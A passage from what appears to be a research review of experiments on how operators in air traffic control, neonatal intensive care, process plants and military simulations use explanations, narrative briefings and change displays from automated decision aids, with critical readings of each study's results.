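| Response time, relative to fixed order | 85% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Usability rating | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |

Students who could choose what information to see trusted the system more. They also responded faster, which isn't surprising, since they could skip information. The difference in performance may well be due to chance, but results varied too much between students for a sample of 36 to show that the two methods work equally well. Vered and colleagues also report a lower workload but give no score for it. Both versions offered explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improved decisions. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) report similar results in a later journal article, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*: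 on-request information increased trust, while performance and usability stayed the same or improved.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice that was right 80% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the system gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed how the system had calculated each vehicle's scores. Every student worked with the basic display, the fuller one, and a choice between them.

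When students could choose, they picked the fuller display on only 41% of missions, averaged over two experiments with 73 and 88 students, although it appeared without delay. About a fifth never picked it. Students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they reported a higher workload when they could choose, perhaps because deciding whether to ask takes effort too.

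The students asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, but they didn't ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of high-risk missions, compared with 37% of low-risk ones). An operator with the same habit would ask about puzzling changes but overlook a routine-looking change with serious consequences.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these results with four of their earlier experiments. Overall, people who always had the fuller display made faster and more accurate decisions than people who always had the basic one, and reported a lower workload. They accepted good advice more often, but were no better at rejecting bad advice. This is some evidence against hiding explanations just to save the user effort. But the students had only one task, and the argument for shorter displays is strongest when operators have other work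 to attend to at the same time.

### When controllers want to know why

Designers can also ask operators when they would want an explanation. In earlier trials, air traffic controllers had preferred displays without explanations. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) then interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* Each controller imagined managing a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict between two aircraft and proposes turning one and changing the other's altitude. The researchers went through 11 goals a controller might have in this situation and asked whether each would require an explanation. The table shows some of the answers.

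| Goal or situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the AI's advice | None, but 1 on request |

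Demand for explanations was highest for tasks that involve accounting for a decision to someone else. Yet the controllers ranked those tasks near the bottom in importance and safety at the top, though with eight people the differences weren't statistically significant. The question about similar conflicts is the closest to update opacity. "I don't see any difference, but the AI sees something different," said one controller, who wanted to know why. The two who didn't ask for an immediate explanation thought one would matter more after the shift.

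For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that brings up a short text or highlights the relevant aircraft, and a way to switch explanations off. A few keywords would be enough. One controller wanted any explanation to appear at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. For reviews afterwards, they wanted more detail, alongside a replay of the radar picture. A system can provide this only if it records its reasons at the time, so even a designer who shows operators very little needs something like AIM's provenance record.

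These are eight people's opinions about an imaginary system, and people don't always ask for what would help them most. For example, withholding explanations from operators who agree with the advice is risky, because they may agree for the wrong reason. In the fuel example, an operator who has read the hazard report may assume that the system withdrew the task because the area is dangerous. This seems sensible, so the operator doesn't ask for an explanation. When the wind drops and the system offers the task again, the operator may conclude that the danger has passed.

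### Changes that nobody asks about

An operator can't ask about a change they didn't notice, and people miss many changes even on simple displays. The display can also make asking harder. When the system withdraws the task in the fuel example, the task disappears from the list along with any "Why?" button beside it, so an operator who has forgotten the task has nothing to click on. For explanation on request to work, the system would have to leave something behind, such as a greyed-out entry marked "withdrawn".

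A threshold doesn't depend on the operator noticing anything, but if it applies to each change separately it can miss combinations, as the 20 km trip wires did in the fuel example. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, though designed for updates, would do better here because it would add the 15 km detour to the 10 km loss of range, for a total of 25 km. However, it would reach the same total for a route 15 km shorter and a range 10 km longer, and notify the operator of improvements that affected nothing. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for a distance that gives more weight to deterioration than to improvement, which would reduce such notices.

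An update that combines with a later input change is harder to catch. Suppose an overnight update requires every aircraft to keep 8 km of range in reserve. This aircraft has 20 km to spare, so its task stays on the list. If all the other tasks stay too, the developer sees no change in the output and announces nothing. The next day, the hazard report arrives without the wind forecast, and the detour leaves the aircraft 5 km to spare. The system withdraws the task, which it would have kept under the old rule.

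An operator who asks why will probably hear about the detour, and may remember a detour of the same length last week that made no difference. To predict this, the developer would have had to test the new version on situations that hadn't happened yet, which is easy for a rule with two inputs but much harder for a system with 22 components. Lower thresholds would catch more of these cases, but operators who may already get too many notices would get more. After the task is gone, the system can still find the full reason by running the new data through the old version, if somebody has kept a copy.

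## Whether a story leads to better decisions

If the argument for stories is right, people who hear a change told as a story should make better decisions about it than people who see a graph, plain text or nothing. Researchers have tested parts of this claim with hospital staff, air traffic controllers, students and online participants. In most experiments, people received a briefing on a situation or an explanation of a single recommendation. None of the experiments gave people a recommendation, changed it and measured how they responded, so the results apply to changed outputs only by analogy.

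### Text and graphs in intensive care

The best evidence on decisions comes from neonatal intensive care, where monitors continuously record a newborn's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood gases and display them as graphs. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) asked 40 doctors and nurses to read records covering about 40 minutes of a baby's care and choose suitable actions from a list of 18. Half the records were graphs, and half were text in which two experts described the baby's state without interpreting it. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and were just as fast, but most said they preferred the graphs.

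Experts can't write such summaries routinely, because some took several hours. A British research project called BabyTalk therefore developed software to write them. Its first program, BT-45, summarizes about 45 minutes of data. It looks for patterns such as spikes, groups related events, selects the ones that seem medically important, and puts them into words.

Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested BT-45 with 35 doctors and nurses at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Each worked through 24 cases from real patients. Eight appeared as graphs, eight as text written by BT-45, and eight as text that a consultant and two experienced nurses had written together. All three versions came with the same background information about the baby. Participants had three minutes per case to tick suitable actions on a list of 18, and nobody told them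 that a computer had written some of the texts.

A participant's score for a case was the share of the appropriate actions they ticked minus the share of the inappropriate actions they ticked. For example, someone who ticked one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

| | Graphs | Experts' text | Computer's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
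| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Seconds to first appropriate action | 73 | 77 | 79 |

Staff did better with the experts' text than with either the graphs or the computer's text. Both differences were statistically significant, although a test of all three versions together just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The benefit was small. If a case has three appropriate actions, a gain of 0.06 amounts to one more correct choice in every five or six cases. Junior nurses seemed to benefit most, but there were only eight of them and the differences between staff groups could be due to chance.

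Staff did no better with the computer's text than with the graphs. Van der Meulen and colleagues still find this encouraging, because the staff used graphs every day and weren't used to reading text like BT-45's. They also scored participants on the share of the actions they ticked that were appropriate, and found no significant differences. The experts' text therefore seems to have helped people think of more of the right actions without making them more selective.

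One weakness is that the same experts wrote the text and decided which actions were appropriate. They tried to avoid clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the text for it, but they may still have emphasised the readings that pointed to their own answers. The graphs had some of the same advantage, since the only events marked on them were those mentioned in the text.

This study tested briefings. The babies' condition changed during each record, but no software recommended a treatment, so the staff had no changed output to interpret. They had to decide what to do from the data, whereas an operator whose system has just withdrawn a task also has to work out what the software did.

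### Why the computer's text did worse

In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, who built BT-45, blame many of its problems on poor narrative. They examined its texts after the experiment and found several faults that would also make a cascade hard to follow.

Some texts left out an event that the reader needed. One said that a baby's blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". In between, the reading had jumped to about 19. The software had correctly attributed the jump to a sensor fault and omitted it, but participants complained that the resulting text made no sense. An account of an aircraft could confuse readers in the same way if it reported that the range had fallen to 90 km and then fallen to 95 km, without mentioning the rise in between.

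BT-45 also handled time badly, dating a group of events by the first one. In one case, staff tried three times to insert a line into a vein, starting at 13:53, and failed each time. If the third attempt, at 14:08, had succeeded, the program would have given 13:53 as the time of the success. This could be a serious error in a story about a cascade, because an operator may infer causes from the order of events.

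BT-45 mostly described each measurement separately, while the experts combined related ones. Across the 24 cases, BT-45 wrote 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the baby's two temperatures, and the experts wrote three. In one case, BT-45 listed both temperatures at the start and reported in a later paragraph that one had fallen. The experts began "He is warm centrally" and described the slow fall in his toe temperature in the same sentence, so a reader doesn't have to compare figures to see that the two temperatures are moving apart.

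Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, discourse analysts from the University of Edinburgh, compared some of the texts. They also thought the experts had been much better at linking related events into a coherent whole, and noted that BT-45's texts had no conclusion.

Judging by the scores, however, narrative seems to have been only part of the problem. The table shows the average score for each text, broken down by the main action the case called for.

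| Main action | Experts' text | Computer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Take no action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust air pressure | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45 matched or nearly matched the experts on five of the eight actions. It did worst when the problem was the monitoring equipment, because its rules gave little importance to readings that looked like sensor faults. In those cases, the faults were what the staff needed to know about. Without them, the average gap between the two texts shrinks by more than half. Better storytelling wouldn't have closed this part of the gap, because the program had discarded the relevant facts before it started writing.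 (There were only three cases per action, so the individual scores are rough.)

The experts' texts also weren't the kind of stories that AIM's designers have in mind. The experts went through the readings roughly in order and deliberately avoided saying what they meant. In the example that Reiter and colleagues print in full, BT-45's text is more explicit about causes. It reports that the baby's oxygen level fell and that "as a result" staff increased the oxygen supply, while the experts only mention the two events together. To test whether narrative structure made the difference, researchers would have to compare two texts with the same facts organised differently, which the BabyTalk experiment didn't do.

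Computer-written summaries can have other benefits. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* reports that software-generated histories of cancer patients made clinicians significantly more efficient in some critical settings, and that the clinicians liked them. Reading a patient's history quickly is similar to catching up after an interruption, though these histories were also briefings.

A modern language model would probably avoid much of BT-45's awkward wording, but it would still have to select the readings that matter. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* evaluates summaries that a language model wrote for neonatal intensive care, using a scoring scheme that clinicians defined. The scores measure the quality of the text, while BabyTalk measured what people did after reading it. Text that scores higher may not lead to better decisions, just as the format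 staff preferred did not in the study by Law and colleagues, where staff preferred the graphs but made better choices with text.

### Air traffic controllers and the storyboard

A European research project called ARTIMATION tested a story on people who direct aircraft. Its software finds pairs or groups of aircraft that are on course to pass too close together, and proposes turns to keep them apart. To find a proposal, it generates many sets of routes, keeps mostly the best ones, and repeatedly varies and recombines them. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of showing the result:

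- The **bare solution** showed the new routes and the instructions for each aircraft, in order.
- The **heat map** added areas of colour based on the routes the software had explored, green where an aircraft could safely go and red where it would cause a conflict.
- The **storyboard** was a series of pictures that went through the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative, and a picture of what the controller would have to do if they put off acting until the last moment.

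The trial had 21 participants, almost certainly 11 experts and 10 students. The paper's methods section gives those numbers, and they fit both the numbers in the interviews and those that *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports for the same trial. The paper's abstract instead gives 10 experts and 11 students. Most of the experts were instructors, and the others were former controllers who worked in research or training. The students were about to start work at control centres.

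For each conflict, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, then looked at the software's proposal for up to a minute. They drew the solution they wanted to use and answered questions about the display. They saw each display with three different conflicts, the first for practice.

| | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who preferred it | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
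| Students who preferred it | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Experts' understanding of how the software reached its solution (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students' understanding of this (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants as a whole rated the bare solution easier to understand (p = 0.03), easier to use (p = 0.049) and more acceptable (p < 0.001) than the storyboard. Trust didn't differ significantly between the displays. The experts said they preferred the bare solution mainly because it let them decide faster. They worried that a controller who stopped to study a storyboard might lose track of the other aircraft.

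*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the first nine experts, gives figures even less favourable to the story. After the harder conflicts, these experts gave each of the three displays an average of 3.44 out of 5 for understanding why the software had proposed its solution. The storyboard was meant to explain this, but they apparently learned nothing from it that they couldn't get from the bare solution. One of them remarked that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool".

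The same report concludes that more explanation increases trust and awareness of the situation, but this rests on small differences in ratings from nine people. They rated the improvement in their awareness at 3.22 with the storyboard and 3.00 with the bare solution, and their confidence at 3.11 and 2.89. In the full trial, trust didn't differ significantly between the displays. *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, the project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research website, describes the outcome as "operational feasibility and partial trust". That is a fair description of the tools, but it doesn't support the storyboard in particular.

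The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity and used it to calculate an index that is supposed to show whether someone is drawn to something or put off by it. The experts all said they preferred the bare solution, but their index was higher for the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts' first reaction to the storyboard was more favourable than their considered opinion, and that familiarity with simple displays may have biased that opinion. But the difference in the index wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088), and the experts had a good practical reason for their preference.

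The trial shows clearly what controllers like, but gives little evidence of how well they decide. Participants drew a solution to every conflict, but the published results include ratings, interviews and physiological measurements, and no score for the quality of the solutions. Even the "task performance" results come from asking participants whether the tool would improve their work. The neonatal staff preferred the display that led to worse choices, and controllers could be making the same mistake. They are probably right about speed, however, because they have to read a storyboard while the aircraft keep moving.

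It's also unclear how much the result counts against the approach of AIM's designers, whose stories are mainly for operators returning from another task. The ARTIMATION participants had no other task and had just watched the conflict develop, so they already had the context that a story would supply. The storyboard explained how to carry out a solution and what the alternatives were. The software made only one proposal for each conflict, so there was no change in its output for the storyboard to trace back to a distant event.

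Participants saw more use for the storyboard and heat map in training, where they would have time to study the software's reasoning. Some suggested that trainees could start with the fuller displays and switch to simpler ones once they trusted the tool. The AIM team had a similar idea of a story that shrinks as the operator catches up, but within one event instead of over months of training.

### Advice that fits the controller's own methods

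Controllers may care less about an explanation than about whether they would have done the same thing. The MAHALO project tested this with 36 controllers, who were Italian and Swedish according to the project's European funder, the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts, then trained software on the recordings to imitate the controllers. In the main trials, the software's advice followed the controller's own style, the group's average style, or a calculated optimum.

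The researchers also varied the explanation. The simplest version showed the proposed course as a line, a second used a diagram of the limits and available solutions, and a third added text to the diagram. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers responded more positively to advice that matched the distance they preferred to keep between aircraft. The amount of explanation had no overall effect, but its effect depended on how well the advice matched the controller's style. Advice that closely matched the controller's style and had little explanation produced the greatest benefits.

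The MAHALO trial can't show that stories fail, because its text wasn't a story, though it does make it less likely that adding words to a good diagram will help an operator much. But agreement is a poor measure of a decision's quality, because a controller may accept advice that repeats their own bad habit. Cocchioni and colleagues themselves warn that software that imitates one controller may perform worse overall.

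Their guidelines recommend more explanation when the person and the system differ, or when the person understands the situation poorly. A changed recommendation often creates such a difference, because an operator who has accepted the earlier plan and started to act on it has in effect adopted it as their own. Neither ARTIMATION nor MAHALO studied this case. The finding that controllers can do without explanations for advice they would have chosen anyway may not apply to advice that contradicts the system's own recommendation from ten minutes earlier.

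### An animated narrator

Two Australian studies tested an animated presenter that is similar to AIM's and belongs to the Defence Science and Technology Group's Virtual Human Storytelling system. Wark and Nowina-Krowicki, from the AIM team, worked on both. In the first, *Evaluating a virtual human storyteller for improved decision support* (Blackmore, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the presenter delivered a complicated briefing about a conflict and its geography, and the researchers measured how much people could recall. Recall is useful to an operator, but someone can remember every event in a briefing and still not know which one should change their plan.

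The second study required people to act on what they were told. For *Evaluating instruction quality across narrative modality using measures of real-time cognitive load*, Smith, Blackmore and colleagues (2021) had 17 students perform three tasks in the video game Minecraft. The students crossed a landscape and collected boxes of medical supplies, then marked what they had seen on a paper map, and finally distributed boxes among loading zones in a harbour. Before each task they watched a video briefing about a fictional territorial dispute and their goals. Five students got the briefing as text over pictures, six from the animated presenter, and six from the presenter's voice without the figure.

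The researchers scored how many of the goals each student achieved. To measure mental effort, they attached a buzzer to each student's shoulder. It went off every three to five seconds, and the student had to press a button each time. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking up most of the person's attention.

Students with the presenter tended to do slightly better than those with text on the first and third tasks, and their scores varied less. Everyone did poorly on the map, with little difference between groups. The presenter's group also had the best results on the buzzer test overall, and the group that heard only the voice did worst on both measures. The COVID-19 pandemic had interrupted recruitment, and Smith and colleagues describe the results as indicative, not statistically significant. Each group had only five or six students, so one unusual student can change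 the result. In the text group, one student had the slowest responses on all three tasks.

The study compared a face, a voice and written words as ways to deliver a story. All three groups received the same story, with the presenter speaking from the script that the first group read on the screen, so even a much larger version of the study couldn't show whether stories help. Plain text did nearly as well as the presenter, which is useful for designers because text is cheaper to produce.

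The study comes closer than the others to testing a response to change. During the first and third tasks, an event such as two minutes passing triggered a second video with new goals, and the students had to adjust. But the video gave their next steps, so they didn't have to work out why anything had changed. Smith and colleagues point out that some students may have ignored the instructions and collected every box they saw. All 17 played video games, which probably made that strategy easier.

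### Context without a story

The main reason AIM's designers give for telling stories is that operators lack context. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) tested the value of context without using a story to deliver it. Each of their 180 online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to decide whether to land a probe.

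Participants looked at six charts of the planned descent, covering measures such as speed, heating and the likely landing site, and made an initial decision. They then saw a recommendation from an "AI Mission Computer" to go ahead or abort, and made a final decision. The recommendation was right 60% of the time and failed under certain weather conditions, which participants weren't told. They completed ten missions without time pressure or feedback.

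One of the four groups had only the charts and the recommendation. A second group first saw three screens of context, showing the navigation data, the weather and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe enough for a landing, and learned whether the computer agreed. A third group got no context, but each recommendation came with a one-sentence explanation that cited two or three of the charts. The fourth group got both the context and the explanations.

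Participants made the right final decision about 70% of the time with no help, and about 80% with context, an explanation or both. All three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but didn't differ significantly from each other. They increased mental effort by similar amounts. Participants who saw the context took longer, although the largest delays came from a separate part of the experiment in which some people had to rate each chart.

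The groups differed more in how they used the recommendation. Those who had only the explanation were somewhat more likely to abandon their initial decision and follow the computer. Srivastava and Feigh interpret this as over-reliance, which context helped to prevent. The explanation always supported the computer's recommendation, even when it was wrong, whereas the context screens did not support any particular decision. A story that describes only the events that led to the system's conclusion may likewise persuade an operator to accept a bad one.

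The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for differences between the groups in how often people switched to the computer's side, but its test statistic (F = 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The data for the no-help and context groups also came from earlier experiments, so the researchers didn't assign people to all four groups at the same time. Differences between the batches of participants could account for part of the result.

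The context was also unusually helpful. It included the weather, and the computer failed in particular kinds of weather, so attentive participants could learn when to distrust the computer. The explanations referred only to the charts and did not include this information. A designer who knew in advance which conditions would make a system fail could display those conditions, but would more likely fix the system. Still, context is supposed to help people catch the machine's mistakes, and here it seems to have done so.

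The experiment gives AIM's designers some evidence that context improves decisions, but not that stories do. Three ordinary screens, with no narrator, plot or sequence of events, improved decisions as much as an explanation did. However, the task was much simpler than AIM's. The same three screens were relevant to every mission, so the experiment's designers knew what context to show. In a cascade, the relevant context could be anywhere in the system, and finding it is a large part of what AIM's generator does.

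A direct test of stories would have to change a recommendation and give everyone the same facts. Suppose operators see the task in the fuel example, spend five minutes on other work, and return to find it withdrawn. One group gets a log with the old and new values. Another gets the same log with the rule that compares range with route, and a third gets the log's facts and the rule as a story. The operators then decide whether to wait for the wind to drop, use another aircraft or overrule the system. In some trials the aircraft starts with 20 km to spare, so waiting can work. In others it starts with only 8 km, so the detour alone rules out the task. If the second and third groups make equally good decisions and both beat the first, the rule helps and the story adds nothing. If the third group does best, the narrative form is helping.

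## Whether change displays help or distract a busy operator

CHEX helped people find changes when that was their only task. Most operators have other duties, and a list of changes distracts from them. Industrial control rooms show how severe this distraction can be, because their alarm systems already send the operator a message for each important change.

### Alarm floods

An alarm in a chemical plant goes off when a measurement, such as a pressure or a liquid level, crosses a set limit. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, explains that people need alarms because a large installation has too many components for anyone to watch individually. It also warns that a badly designed alarm system can create more problems than it solves.

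The industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them. The usual threshold is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, according to exida's *product spotlight silalarm v2.10 alarm flood suppression*, a page promoting alarm flood software. *understand cure high alarm rates*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, estimates that operators can possibly keep up with that rate for a short time if the alarms are simple. It adds that rates in the hundreds per 10 minutes, lasting for hours, are common.

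The best-known example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The official investigation found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, which is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the flood threshold. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and couldn't get out because a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms among the factors that made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the control-room graphics for giving no overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

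The false valve reading made the fault at Milford Haven especially hard to find, but operators can miss a cause even when every message is correct. Suppose a pump fails. The flow beyond it drops, the tank it feeds runs low, the tank behind it fills up, and a temperature rises because less liquid is carrying heat away. Each measurement crosses its limit and sets off an accurate alarm, but the operator still has to work out that all four alarms have one cause. Their order may not help, because a measurement that is normally close to its limit will set off an alarm early, even if it is one of the last things the failure affects.

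An operator who treats each alarm as a separate problem might refill one tank and drain the other while the pump stays broken. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms, says that in general the right response depends on the underlying condition of the process. Acknowledging an alarm does not change that condition. The current international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), separates detecting a problem from diagnosing it and responding to it. In an alarm flood, the operator has plenty of help detecting problems but little time to diagnose them.

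Engineers can remove some unnecessary alarms fairly easily. In *OperAItor*'s plant, for example, each alarm has some built-in slack, called hysteresis, so that a measurement hovering at its limit doesn't set off the same alarm repeatedly. This doesn't help with the failed pump, because its four alarms each go off only once and for a good reason.

Alarms make a noise, flash and require someone to acknowledge them. A table or timeline of changes at the side of the screen does none of this, so a busy operator could probably ignore it.

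### An experiment with three duties

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, tested whether such displays help people who have several things to do. They had 62 students defend a ship in a simulation based on the work of officers aboard Canadian frigates. Each student had three duties:

- Classify every aircraft on the radar as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile by counting how many of five characteristics, such as low altitude or the presence of weapons, were threatening.
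- Judge how soon each hostile aircraft would reach the ship.
- Destroy the hostile aircraft with missiles, only one of which could be in the air at a time.

The students played 16 four-minute scenarios with up to ten aircraft on the screen at once. In half of the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while they answered three questions about the mission. The aircraft kept moving during this time.

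Twenty-one students had no aid. Another 21 had a timeline that showed each aircraft as a bar moving towards a red line, which marked the moment of impact. The remaining 20 had a change table modelled on CHEX.

| | No aid | Timeline | Change table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action after an interruption | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Shifts of gaze between areas of the screen, first 3 s | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
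| Time looking at the centre of the radar, first 40 s | 3.2 s | 9.7 s | 12.2 s |
| Time looking at the edge of the radar, first 40 s | 10.4 s | 0.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Time looking at the aid, first 40 s | – | 1.7 s | 1.0 s |

Students with either aid took significantly longer to resume work after an interruption than those with no aid. The type of display accounted for about 13% of the variation between students (partial eta squared = 0.13), just below the conventional threshold of 0.14 for a large effect. All three groups made decisions more slowly in the first 20 seconds after an interruption. In the next 20 seconds, students with no aid returned to their earlier speed, while those with an aid still seemed slower, though this difference was only marginal (p = 0.08).

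Hodgetts and colleagues measured defence by how much time each hostile aircraft still needed to reach the ship when the student destroyed it. The display again had an effect size of 0.13. Students with the timeline did significantly worse than those with no aid. Students with the table also tended to do worse, but that difference fell short of significance (p < 0.10), so the evidence that a change table harms defence is weaker than the evidence that it slows recovery. Neither group caught up as they practised during the two-hour session.

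The students with an aid barely looked at it. Hodgetts and colleagues think the aids still did harm because deciding whether to look at a display takes effort, and people under a heavy load tend to fix their attention on one part of the screen (attentional tunnelling). The eye movements fit this explanation. In the first three seconds after an interruption, students with an aid moved their gaze between areas less often (effect size 0.22), and over the next half-minute they concentrated on the middle of the radar. Students with the table also reported more mental effort and time pressure than those with no aid. Students with the timeline didn't report significantly more of either, although their defence suffered most, so asking operators whether a display burdens them may not reveal the problem.

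Tunnelling may not fully explain the eye movements. Students with no aid spent three times as long looking at the edge of the radar as at its centre, although Hodgetts and colleagues consider the edge of limited relevance to the task. They suggest these students were trying to take in the radar and the aircraft data beside it at the same time. Adding a panel to the screen could also have changed where students found it convenient to rest their eyes, regardless of workload.

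The experiment also didn't test the change table in the situation where it is most useful, when something important has happened while the operator was away. To isolate the effect of losing concentration, Hodgetts and colleagues made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption, or in the 20 seconds before and after it. This limitation doesn't explain the weaker defence, however, because the difference between the displays was about the same in scenarios without an interruption.

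### Better awareness and worse defence

Hodgetts and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by the same research group, students had better situation awareness with either the timeline or a simplified version of the CHEX table (Vachon, Lafond and colleagues, 2011, *Supporting situation awareness*). Those with the table also judged their own awareness more accurately.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A display full of information can improve awareness, so a designer who tested only awareness would have approved both aids. But defence depends on what the person does with the knowledge and how soon. A student who has read the table may know more about the aircraft and still fire later, because reading it took time.

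This affects how much weight to give other evaluations. If operators can describe the situation better with a new display, the display has informed them, but the test also has to measure their other work to show how much it suffered.

### The same table with one duty and with four

Two later experiments from the group show more directly that whether a change display helps or distracts depends on the operator's other work. *Supporting dynamic change detection* used the same simulation and a closer copy of CHEX. In the first experiment, 51 students had to notice when an aircraft turned hostile while also classifying aircraft, judging how urgent each threat was and firing missiles. In the second, 39 other students only had to report aircraft that turned hostile, while the computer did the classifying.

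| Effect of adding the table | Four duties | Only spotting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | No significant difference (14.9% with the table, 13.2% without) | Far fewer |
| Speed of detection | No significant difference | Faster |
| Mental load, out of 10 | Rose from 6.3 to 7.2 | Fell from 7.2 to 6.0 |
| Hits on the ship | More | Not part of the task |
| Share of time looking at the table | 2.4% | 11.5% |

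When operators had four duties, the table did not serve its purpose and made the defence worse. The ship took more hits, a fairly large difference of 0.77 standard deviations. When operators had only one duty, the table reduced missed changes by 1.6 standard deviations, which agrees with the original CHEX results.

The table was more cluttered than the original. Each scenario had 33 changes, of which only eight were critical, and the table listed all 33 without marking the critical ones. It also used a separate row for each changed characteristic. But clutter alone can't explain the failure, since the students with one duty had time to sort through the same table and did well with it.

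Eye tracking also showed that students missed changes in two ways. Sometimes they never looked at the aircraft that had changed, and sometimes they looked straight at it, or at its row in the table, and still didn't react. When students had four duties, the table made the second kind of failure more common. Students with the table looked at the changes they missed in this way for about 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds without it, so they seem to have had the information in front of them but lacked the capacity to make sense of it.

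The experiment may underestimate how many changes students missed when they were busy, because any action on the aircraft within 15 seconds counted as noticing the change. A student might have clicked on the aircraft for another reason. This would affect both groups, but it makes their similar miss rates less informative than the hits on the ship.

The participants in all these experiments were students with an hour or two of practice. Hodgetts and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people used the timeline more effectively only after they had gained experience. Professional operators who have worked with a change table for months might read it at a glance, but nobody in this line of research has tested them.

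### Showing only what the operator missed

Both papers suggest that the software should put the most important changes first, or show them on the radar so that the operator doesn't have to look elsewhere. Hodgetts and colleagues also suggest hiding the aid immediately after an interruption, when the operator is busiest, and bringing it back gradually.

Another option is to show a change only if the operator has overlooked it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training programmes. Each acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy crossing hostile territory, while three simulated operators flew uncrewed aircraft to search for missiles ahead of it. The commander could stop the convoy, change its route or reassign the aircraft.

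An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze on the main map display. When something critical happened, such as the loss of an aircraft, the software waited three seconds. It then showed a short message, changed a colour or flashed a red box, but only if the commander hadn't yet looked at the relevant part of the display. Unlike a "Why?" button, this doesn't depend on the operator noticing the change first.

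Everyone completed one trial with the cues and one without, and left the task twice in each trial to do other work. Jei and colleagues scored each trial out of 100, with 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for speed and 15 for reporting air strikes that came too late. Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but only among students who had done the trial without cues first. Students who had started with the cues scored about the same in both trials (p = 0.77).

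Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. Suppose the cues and one trial's practice each raise scores by about 10 points. Students who got the cues second would improve by about 20 points. Students who got them first would lose 10 points when the cues disappeared and gain 10 from practice, so their scores wouldn't change. Jei and colleagues suggest instead that people may need some familiarity with the task before they can use the cues well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different advice about giving the cues to beginners.

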